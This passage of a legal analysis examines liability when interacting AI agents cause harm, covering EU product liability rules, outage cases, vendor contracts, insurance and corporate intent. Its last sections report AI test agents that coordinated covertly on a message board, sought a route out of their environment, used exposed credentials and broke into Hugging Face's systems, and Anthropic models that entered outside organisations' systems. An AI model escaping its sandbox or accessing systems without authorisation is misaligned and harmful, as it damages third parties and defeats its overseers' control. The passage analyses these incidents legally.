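The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. This is difficult because the evidence is on the group's computers.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The label, the tablets and the hospital records should be enough. The court must keep the disclosure necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it may require the defendant to present the material in an easily understandable form. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from what it holds. This matters when the raw evidence is thousands of lines of messages between agents.

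The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Under the preamble, a lack of legally required logging counts as breaking such a rule. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.

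A patient whom the system tells to take twice the prescribed dose has good reason to treat the whole system as the product, because that product has obviously malfunctioned. If the product were the dosing agent alone, the vendor could answer that the label was correct for the order the agent read. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect, as an overdose is of a wrong label.

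In harder cases, a claimant may need Article 10(4). If they face excessive difficulties despite disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, they only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This standard helps claimants in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. Under the preamble, they also need not explain how the AI system works. In the earlier variation, the traces are lost, and experts put the chance that one of the three agents made the decisive error at 90% and the chance that the dosing agent made it at 35%. A claim about the whole system would easily meet the "likely" standard, but a claim about the dosing agent probably would not.

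The defendant may rebut all of these presumptions. It also has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. This defence would fail for the pharmacy group, because one trial order would have revealed the fault. The power company whose agents interpreted "stable" differently might try it, although researchers had already described communication failures of that type.

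### Who is liable, and for what

If the court finds both the group and the dosing agent's vendor liable, their liability is joint and several. Neither can reduce its liability to the patient by citing the other's conduct or a contract term, though they may still have claims against each other. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and normally loses the claim ten years after the product was put on the market or into service.

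Only natural persons can recover losses. The law covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, except property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for any professional purpose. Pure financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not qualify on their own.

These limits exclude many interaction failures. A resident injured in the second blackout could claim, but a shop that only lost sales could not. The factory that ordered ten times too much material has no claim against its vendors under these rules, and neither do customers who paid more because pricing agents followed one another's prices. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used these rules against OpenAI.

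### How far member states have got

EU countries must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so with less than four months left. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

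Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, the justice ministry's consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and Januschewsky found that no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

A patient could be worse off in a country that is late in implementing the directive. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so the patient could not rely on it directly against the pharmacy group. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may sometimes claim damages from the state for the delay.

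National laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith expects Finland to keep excluding the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany retains it with an exception for genetic engineering. Finnish and Swedish drafts use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain, though it is uncertain whether the EU allows this.

Systems that were running before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. But the European Union treats a system as a new product once an update or the system's own continuous learning substantially modifies it. A pharmacy group that connected its agents in 2025 and gives them substantially different tasks in 2027 could therefore come under the new law.

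### What victims lost with the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who cannot use product liability. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The proposal would have helped victims prove claims under their own country's negligence rules, without creating strict liability. A court could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of the duty of care if they refused. Once the victim had established the defendant's fault, the court could also have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output, if a connection was reasonably likely. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk,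 the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

The withdrawn proposal would have mattered most against deployers that are not manufacturers. If a court decided that the pharmacy group had merely used other companies' products, the patient would have to prove negligence under national law without the new directive's presumptions. The proposal would have let the court presume that careless testing led to the wrong label. It would also have covered claims by companies and any type of loss that national law recognises, including some of the financial and privacy losses that product liability leaves out.

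The presumption might not have helped with interaction failures, because it connected a defendant's fault to the output of "the AI system", in the singular. A court would first have had to decide whether the pharmacy's three agents were one system or three. If it chose three, the patient would have had to link the defendant's fault to the dosing agent's label in particular, which is possible here but much harder when nobody can tell which agent made the decisive error.

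## Who finally pays once contracts, vendors and insurers come in?

The deployer usually ends up paying the largest share of the cost, which is often larger than its share of the blame. Its contracts limit what it can recover from its vendors, and it may have to cover a bankrupt vendor's share. But some victims, especially those who lost only money, have no right to recover their losses from anyone.

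### The AWS outage

In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, interfered with each other and took down DynamoDB, a database service. The processes were ordinary software, not AI agents, but the outage closely resembled an interaction failure because each process followed its own rules and neither would have caused the outage alone.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes the mechanism. Other computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. A program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan of the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so the service doesn't depend on any one copy. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

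On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran into long delays after making this check. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them, then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had applied. At the same time, the slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed all the service's addresses in that region. No Enactor could apply another plan after that, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

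DynamoDB was down from 11:48 pm to 2:40 am Pacific time, but other services that relied on it took much longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and reconnection work piled up faster than the system could finish it. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers came into use before their network settings had reached them. They failed automatic health checks, which led the software to remove working equipment from service. The disruption ended at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began.

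### What AWS customers could claim

CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations. Their contracts entitled them to very little. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Service Level Agreement* gives customers a credit towards future bills when the service is available for less than 99.99% of a month. The credit is 10% of that month's DynamoDB charges in the affected region if availability is at least 99%, 25% if it is at least 95% but below 99%, and 100% if it is below 95%.

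DynamoDB was down for 172 of October's 44,640 minutes, so even if every request failed during that time, its availability for the month was about 99.6%. An online shop that paid $2,000 for DynamoDB that month and lost $50,000 in sales would therefore get a credit of $200, and only if it applied for the credit and supplied records of the failed requests.

The shop could not sue for the rest under the standard contract. AWS's customer agreement, updated in June 2026, excludes liability for unavailable services and for lost profits, revenue or customers. It limits any other liability to what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. Customers of AWS's American company must bring claims in individual arbitration rather than a class action. AWS revised the liability section in September 2025, shortly before the outage, to mention limits imposed by applicable law.

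AWS could still choose to pay more. CyberCube expected AWS to compensate companies for the downtime to avoid lawsuits, but according to Claims Journal (2025), direct claims had little chance of success because of the service agreement.

### The economic loss rule

Many people who lose money in an outage have no contract with the company responsible. For example, a courier might have had nothing to deliver because the online shop was down. The courier would have to sue AWS in negligence, and the economic loss rule would probably defeat the claim. This rule means a careless company does not normally have to compensate people for financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage.

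Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, explained the rule for a unanimous California Supreme Court. A leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles lasted four months and led about 15,000 people to relocate. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company, but none alleged an injury or property damage. The court rejected their claims, mainly because it saw no workable way to decide which of the many people affected should recover.

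The main exception is for a "special relationship", where the person who lost money was meant to benefit from a particular transaction. In an earlier case, a landlord hired a contractor to renovate a tenant's restaurant, and the contractor finished late. The tenant could sue the contractor for lost income even though they had no contract with each other. A company whose agents manage a renovation could be liable to a tenant on the same basis.

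In the power-grid example, a shop whose frozen food spoiled in the second blackout has lost property and can at least argue for compensation, but a shop that lost only an evening's sales probably gets nothing. The rule therefore excludes much of the harm that business agents are likely to cause.

Courts also apply an economic loss rule between companies that do have a contract, to stop a customer from using a negligence claim to avoid the contract's terms. Delta Air Lines faced this rule after it cancelled 7,000 flights because of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers in July 2024. The update relied on a 21st input, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20, a mismatch much like the one between the pharmacy's stock and dosing agents.

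CrowdStrike's contract with Delta limited its liability and excluded indirect losses. In 2025, a Georgia judge applied the economic loss rule and dismissed major parts of Delta's suit, reasoning that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed otherwise (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). She let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed. Delta alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error (The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to lose or to recover only a few million dollars.

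Gross negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness, and in some places a contract cannot exclude liability for it. AWS's agreement with customers in the European Union removes both the exclusions and the cap on liability in such cases. A customer would have trouble proving gross negligence in the October outage, because the Enactor checked its plan and failed only through an unlikely coincidence of timing. The case would be easier to make against a vendor that never tested its agent with any other agent.

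### Dividing a $1,000,000 judgment

The economic loss rule does not affect the pharmacy's patient, who suffered a physical injury. Suppose the patient wins $1,000,000 in an American court against the pharmacy group and two of its vendors, and the contracts don't let the group recover the full amount.

In most states the jury gives each responsible party a percentage of the blame, a system called comparative fault. Under the Restatement, juries should consider how risky each party's conduct was, whether the party knew of the risk, and how strongly the conduct contributed to the harm. The jury can also assign a share to the patient. If it assigned the patient 10% for ignoring a warning about the new tablets, the award would fall to $900,000.

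Here the jury assigns no fault to the patient and 60% to the group, for connecting the agents without testing them together. It assigns 25% to the stock agent's vendor for not explaining that substitutions appear only in a separate field, and 15% to the dosing agent's vendor for not warning that its agent does not read that field. The stock vendor is bankrupt and uninsured. The dosing vendor's contract with the group caps its liability to the group at $50,000.

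| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Patient receives | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Pharmacy group bears | $950,000 | $600,000 |
| Stock vendor bears | $0 | $0 |
| Dosing vendor bears | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full $1,000,000 from the group. Through contribution, the group recovers nothing from the stock vendor and only $50,000 of the $150,000 that the dosing vendor should have paid. The group therefore bears $950,000, although its share based on the jury's allocation of fault was $600,000.

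Under several liability, each party owes the patient only its own share. The group pays $600,000, the dosing vendor pays $150,000, and the patient does not recover the bankrupt vendor's $250,000. The dosing vendor pays three times as much as before because the patient never agreed to the cap, which limits only what the vendor owes the group.

For the same reason, it matters whom the patient collects from under joint and several liability. If the patient collects $150,000 directly from the dosing vendor and $850,000 from the group, the group saves $100,000, so it has good reason to want the vendor in the lawsuit from the start.

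Many states combine the two rules. In California, liability for a fault-based claim is joint and several for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but several for pain and suffering. If the award were $700,000 for economic losses and $300,000 for pain and suffering, the patient could collect $880,000 from the group and $45,000 from the dosing vendor. The group would recover $50,000 from the dosing vendor and bear $830,000. The patient would lose only $75,000 to the stock vendor's bankruptcy.

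Some other states divide a bankrupt party's share among the remaining parties. The dosing vendor's share would then rise from $150,000 to $200,000, but if the patient collected everything from the group, the group would still bear $950,000 of the loss because of the cap.

The patient could win without showing which agent failed, but the group may have to show this when it seeks contribution from the vendors. Each vendor will argue that its own agent mattered little and that the fault was in how the group combined the agents. If the group kept poor traces, it will struggle to prove otherwise.

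### What vendors promise in their contracts

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. When a deployer's vendor is AWS, the standard terms mostly require the deployer to indemnify AWS. The deployer must defend and compensate AWS when a third party brings a claim over the deployer's use of the services. AWS provides the services "as is" and promises to defend the deployer only against claims that the services infringe someone's intellectual property.

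Even that promise does not apply when the infringement results from combining the services with another product, software or data. The exclusion concerns intellectual property, not injuries, but vendors commonly take the same approach more broadly, accepting some responsibility for their own product and none for what customers connect to it. Under such terms, an interaction failure will nearly always be the customer's responsibility.

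These terms matter for AI agents because AWS rents out language models through its Bedrock service under the customer agreement and additional service terms. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 had a similar structure. They generally limited liability to 12 months' fees, and the vendors' indemnities covered intellectual property claims but excluded most combinations with other companies' technology.

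If the dosing vendor had a customer indemnity like AWS's, it could ask the pharmacy group to repay even the $50,000, leaving the group to pay the full $1,000,000. The group would have a fair chance of resisting, because many American courts enforce a promise to cover another party's negligence only if the contract states it clearly, and AWS's clause does not mention negligence.

The dosing vendor may rent its model from another company. If it spent $30,000 on the model in the year before the accident, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit its claim against the model's supplier to that amount. Each contract in the chain shifts losses towards the companies that use the technology, ending with the deployer.

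Under AWS's terms for small businesses in Australia, customers do not have to indemnify AWS for losses caused by its gross negligence. The contract defines this narrowly, as negligence by "an employee who has authority to bind AWS" who wilfully disregards an obvious risk. A failure like the October outage would rarely qualify, because it arose from the interaction between two programs and probably no senior employee knew of the danger.

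Large deployers can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap for claims involving injuries. Smaller firms have little power to do so, as *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) notes. A regional pharmacy group may have to accept its vendors' terms or do without their agents.

### When nobody can tell which element failed

In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, proposed a rule for victims who know that a connected system harmed them but not which company's part was responsible. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, calls such a system a "commercial and technological unit". If companies cooperate under contracts to supply different elements of the system, and the victim can show that at least one element caused the harm in a way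 that creates liability, all the companies that might be responsible would be jointly and severally liable.

The report's example is a smart home. Company A makes the alarm, B makes the home system, C installs everything and D provides the software platform. A burglar breaks in and the alarm doesn't alert the police. If the homeowner can rule out C and any outside cause, but nobody knows whether A, B or D was at fault, the homeowner can recover the full loss from any of the three. A company that supplied only the internet connection would normally fall outside the unit, because the equipment works with any connection.

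Courts would decide whether several elements form a unit by looking at whether the companies market them together, how much the elements depend on one another technically, and how specific the combination is. The experts argued that suppliers are best placed to control the risks of combining their products and can agree in advance how to divide the cost. The experts also worried that companies might otherwise split one system into artificially separate parts to hide who is responsible.

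The pharmacy's three agents would probably not qualify, because their vendors never worked together and the pharmacy group chose the combination. Three agents that their makers advertised as a ready-made set would be much more likely to qualify. Even then, the patient would have to show that at least one element caused the harm "in a way triggering liability". The rule helps the patient when one agent was defective and nobody knows which, but not when all three were sound and only the combination was dangerous.

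A unit could also help the deployer recover money. Ordinarily, a company that has paid the victim can claim from each other party only that party's share, so it bears the share of any party that is bankrupt. The experts proposed making a unit's members jointly liable for their combined share to a payer outside the unit. If the stock and dosing vendors formed a unit, the pharmacy group could claim the full $400,000 from the dosing vendor and would bear only $600,000. The $50,000 cap could still block that claim, and the vendors might argue that the pharmacy group also belonged to the unit because it had connected the agents.

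The report also discusses an alternative from the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules written by legal scholars. Under these rules, each possible wrongdoer pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the earlier example of lost traces, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 15%, three independent companies would owe $400,000, $350,000 and $150,000 of a $1,000,000 loss. The patient would do better than if they lost against all three, but would have to collect from each company and bear the risk that one cannot pay.

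### Recourse under the EU directive

The new product liability directive does not include the idea of a commercial and technological unit, so the victim must show that each company is liable. A manufacturer that pays the victim may then seek recourse from the others, but the European Union leaves the details to national law. The pharmacy group's share, and the effect of a contractual cap on it, could therefore differ between Germany and France.

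Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract to waive its right of recourse against that company. If the dosing vendor had 30 employees and modest revenue, and the group had signed such a waiver, the group could recover nothing from the vendor, but the patient could still sue it directly. The directive has no equivalent rule for larger vendors, so a deployer would have to check whether national law allows a waiver.

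The 2019 expert group wanted courts to presume facts in the victim's favour when a system had failed to record the necessary information. It also suggested that a company that had to pay because of such a presumption could claim the money back from the producer that supplied the system without adequate logging. The pharmacy group could use a rule like this if a vendor's agent kept no usable record of what it had read, but not if the group itself had deleted the records.

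### What insurers cover

Insurance could pay the $950,000 if the deployer has the right kind. Liability insurance covers what a company owes to other people. Cyber insurance often covers the company's own losses from an outage, sometimes including an outage at a supplier.

Insurance for outages usually starts only after a waiting period, often of eight to twelve hours. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a shop that depended only on DynamoDB was offline for less than three hours and would have recovered nothing under such a policy. CyberCube estimated that the outage would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million and thought the lower end more likely. According to Actuarial Review, the CrowdStrike failure cost American companies more than $5 billion by one estimate, but insurers paid for far less because of waiting periods and because many companies had not bought cover.

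Insurers also avoid paying for losses that someone else has already reimbursed. United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had fully compensated the airline (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

Liability policies written before AI agents became common often do not mention AI. A policy that covers a pharmacy's dispensing errors would normally cover a wrong label whether a person or a program wrote it. But in January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors.

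Such exclusions could be especially harsh for interaction failures. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, although some read it more narrowly in an exclusion. If only one agent in a chain used generative AI, an insurer could argue that the entire loss arose from it, even if the main fault was that an ordinary program dropped a field. If that argument succeeded, the pharmacy group would have to pay the $950,000 itself.

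Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such cover suits a company whose model becomes less accurate over time. It may not help the pharmacy group, because all three of its agents performed as expected. A deployer of several agents should make sure its policy covers harm from the combined system, not only a drop in each agent's performance.

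When an insurer pays, it normally takes over the deployer's claims against the vendors, subject to the same liability caps. The pharmacy group's insurer could therefore recover no more than $50,000 from the dosing vendor. Insurers have good reason to read vendors' contracts before setting a premium, and to charge more when the caps are low.

Insurers also worry about many policyholders suffering losses at once. They can pay for one pharmacy's overdose fairly easily, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and a fault in it could harm all their customers in the same week. CyberCube considered the AWS outage well within what insurers had planned for, partly because it was short. Insurers have much less experience to draw on when estimating how often AI agents will fail together.

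This lack of experience also complicates proposals for compulsory insurance. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought compulsory insurance was more suitable where harm is more frequent or severe and the operator is less likely to be able to pay for it. But it warned that if no insurer will cover an unfamiliar risk, requiring insurance amounts to banning the technology. It suggested that a legal limit on liability could partly solve this by making the risk easier to insure, though some victims would not be fully compensated.

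## Can a company know or intend what no single agent or employee did?

A company can sometimes know something that no employee fully knew, but courts rarely find that it intended something nobody in it intended. The pharmacy's patient can win compensation without proving what anyone knew. A prosecutor usually has to prove both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, because most serious crimes require both. Fraud claims and many civil penalties have similar requirements.

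These requirements separate people who deserve punishment from people who made a mistake. Some offences have no such requirement. For example, American law makes it a misdemeanour to ship a misbranded medicine across state lines, even by accident.

A company has no mind of its own, so courts usually treat what its people knew and intended as what the company knew and intended. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime at work, at least partly to benefit the company. This rule doesn't help a prosecutor when each employee knew only part of what was happening, or when AI agents did the work.

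### Adding up what employees know

The leading American case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew cash by handing a teller two to four cheques at once. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but together they always came to more. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a subpoena.

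The jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank. The judge had told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability just because no one person had all of it.

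The court did not add up intentions in the same way. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty to report. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, once knowingly skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees also suspected that he was a bookmaker avoiding the reporting rule, but failed to ask whether his withdrawals were reportable.

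The D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge in a civil fraud case, *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010). The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials and promised that it had no conflicts of interest. It also worked for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act and won about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties. The D.C. Circuit set the award aside because the trial judge had let jurors pool all employees' knowledge.

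The court feared that plaintiffs could prove fraud from "scraps of innocent knowledge" held by people who had never been in contact. A company could then be liable even if it had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court also saw less need for the doctrine because the False Claims Act already covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If SAIC's structure had prevented it from learning about its conflicts, the government could use that structure to prove recklessness. SAIC still had to pay damages for breach of contract, which did not require a guilty state of mind.

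Suppose a bank replaces its tellers with three agents. One records each cheque as a separate item, another pays out the total, and a third reports any single item above $10,000. The bank's systems hold every fact needed for a report, but the third agent never files one. The First Circuit's instruction covers what employees know, and software is not an employee. A prosecutor would therefore have to rely on what the staff who set up the agents knew. If one of them knew the reporting rule and another knew how the agents recorded cheques, the First Circuit would let a jury combine their knowledge. The D.C. Circuit would probably ask whether the bank had organised the work recklessly.

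### The English senior-manager rule

Under English law, a company traditionally committed a crime requiring a guilty mind only if one person who represented its "directing mind and will" committed it. The people who qualified were usually the board and a few senior officers. The test suits a small firm whose owner makes every decision but works badly for large companies that spread decisions among many people.

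Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes can make a company guilty. From December 2023, a company could be guilty of an economic crime committed by a senior manager (HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*). Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to all offences, including computer misuse, from 29 June 2026 (Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)). The manager must have acted within their actual or apparent authority.

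Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a senior manager as anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that real influence matters more than job titles, and that having a good compliance programme is not a defence for the company.

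The new rule still requires one manager to commit the whole offence. Suppose one manager at the pharmacy group knows that the stock agent changes tablet strengths, and another knows that the dosing agent ignores those changes. Neither knows that patients will get the wrong dose, and section 250 does not combine what they know. The rule is therefore much more useful against a manager who knowingly runs dangerous agents than against a company where nobody understood how the agents worked together.

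### Reading intent from a company's system

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant proposes looking for a company's state of mind in its systems of conduct, policies and practices, a model she calls "systems intentionality". Someone who follows a cake recipe shows that they intend to make a cake, even if a food processor does some of the work. Similarly, under this model, a company that operates a system shows that it intends the conduct the system produces and knows the main features needed to make the system work.

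A court would examine the system the company actually runs, regardless of its official policy. If the company keeps using a system that produces an unexpected result, and starts to profit from that result, the claim that it was a mistake becomes hard to believe. If the system's design tends to cause a result, and the system usually does cause it, a court may find that the company intended it. A company may be reckless if it continues despite an obvious risk or repeated harm and takes no steps to check or correct the system.

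The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) gave this model important support. A training college removed key checks meant to protect people from enrolling in unsuitable courses, or enrolling without realising it, and running up large debts. The court held that this was unconscionable even without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer, as Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains.

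Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning consistent with Bant's model. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says two others arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, but she accepts that the court's support was partial. The case concerned a civil consumer statute, so it does not set a general rule for crimes. The judges also left open which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, whereas Gordon accepted that a system can develop from everyday practice. Bant prefers the broader view because senior people could otherwise avoid responsibility by not noticing what their company does.

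This disagreement matters for AI agents because nobody approves the habits they develop among themselves. Bant's model includes automated tools, but it works best when a system behaves as its design tends to make it behave. The pharmacy's first overdose looks like a mistake, because the group designed its system to send the right dose. If the group learned of ten similar labels and left the agents connected, a court using her model could find the group reckless without identifying a reckless employee.

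### Whose knowledge counts when programs deal with each other?

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), trading programs made contracts that no human had reviewed. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own program. In April 2017, an error by Quoine cut that program off from outside price data, and it stopped placing new orders. The exchange's software then forced some customers to buy the cryptocurrency ether to repay loans. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2, whose program used a preset fallback price when it lacked market data. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the usual price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

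Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. A program cannot know about a mistake in the legal sense, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he tried to exploit such a mistake. The relevant period ran from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The court found no such knowledge, and B2C2 won.

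The majority focused on the programmer because a program of this kind generally does only what its programmer told it to, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports. That reasoning fits today's agents poorly. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* distinguishes programs that always give the same output for the same input from AI systems that may not. The pharmacy's case also involves programmers at three vendors, and perhaps none of them knows about the other agents.

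The period the court examined in *Quoine* matters more to a deployer. If knowledge gained while a program is running counts, a company cannot rely only on what its engineers expected at launch. The pharmacy group's relevant knowledge would then include what its staff learned from complaints and alerts before the overdose. But *Quoine* was a contract case, and a criminal court would not have to follow it.

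### The Operational Agency proposal

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's features for evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would be evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes evidence of foresight, and its safeguards evidence of care. The AI would not become a legal person. Courts would use a diagram of the links between people, companies and agents to help decide how much responsibility each human or company bears.

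If a developer rewards an agent for getting around copyright protection, that is strong evidence of what the developer wanted. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might instead point to recklessness or negligence. A logged warning that an action was risky could help show that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

The proposal is less convincing when it treats what a model learned in training as evidence of what its developer should have known. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every danger, so nearly any accident could look foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang also rely on *Bank of New England* for the idea that a company's knowledge and purpose can come from many employees together. In that case, the First Circuit let jurors add up what different employees knew, but it required either a wilful employee or flagrant indifference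 to find intent. The D.C. Circuit refused to add up employees' knowledge in a fraud case.

Interaction failures create a further problem because each agent's goal may be harmless. The pharmacy's agents were trying to supply a medicine, label it and send it. These goals are not evidence of intent to hurt anyone, and perhaps none of the agents predicted the overdose. The missing cross-check is evidence of poor care, but the patient could use it to prove negligence even without the proposal. The proposal would add more in a case with detailed logs, as long as the court did not treat an agent's plan as proof that the company shared it.

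### What did OpenAI know?

Before the attack on Hugging Face, different people at OpenAI knew different things. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and the staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using the message board and looking for a route to other systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response still did not understand in early July why the messages mattered.

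Under the First Circuit's approach, a jury could combine these facts and find that OpenAI knew its agents were cooperating and could get out. The jury would have a harder time finding that OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so a prosecutor would want to find out whether any employee noticed. Without evidence that someone did, the combined facts show that OpenAI knew of a danger, which supports recklessness better than intent.

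Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a court would look at how OpenAI handled alerts. On-call staff could advise continuing a test without making sure that leaders understood what the agents were doing. That may have been careless, but a court would need stronger evidence to call it reckless. It is also not necessarily wilful blindness, which American criminal law treats as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said wilful blindness requires someone to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and leaders who never understood the warning did neither.

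Under the English rule, a prosecutor would have to prove that a senior manager personally committed an offence. Under Bant's model, a court could consider OpenAI's whole response, including its decision to resume cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repeated warnings make this look less like an isolated mistake. But OpenAI had taken the compromised service offline, withdrawn the agents' credentials and restricted their requests. These steps are evidence against indifference, even though they failed.

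### Do computer-crime laws reach the attack?

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a plausible case under its provision against intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a capable hacking model with safeguards switched off and a possible route to the internet. As of 3 August 2026, no court had decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

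Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. OpenAI intended to run the test, but there is no public evidence that anyone there intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across a network and caused damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a claim over a harmful software update proceed, but Porsche had sent that update to the plaintiff's car on purpose.

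In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but it said a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic's case may be even harder to prosecute on this theory, because an accidental connection is weaker evidence of intent than a deliberate one.

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but an executive order cannot remove the statute's intent requirement.

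Hugging Face could also consider a civil claim, because the statute lets victims sue for damage or loss. It would still need to prove a violation, including intentional access. The statute bars civil claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face could not succeed just by showing that OpenAI had built its test carelessly.

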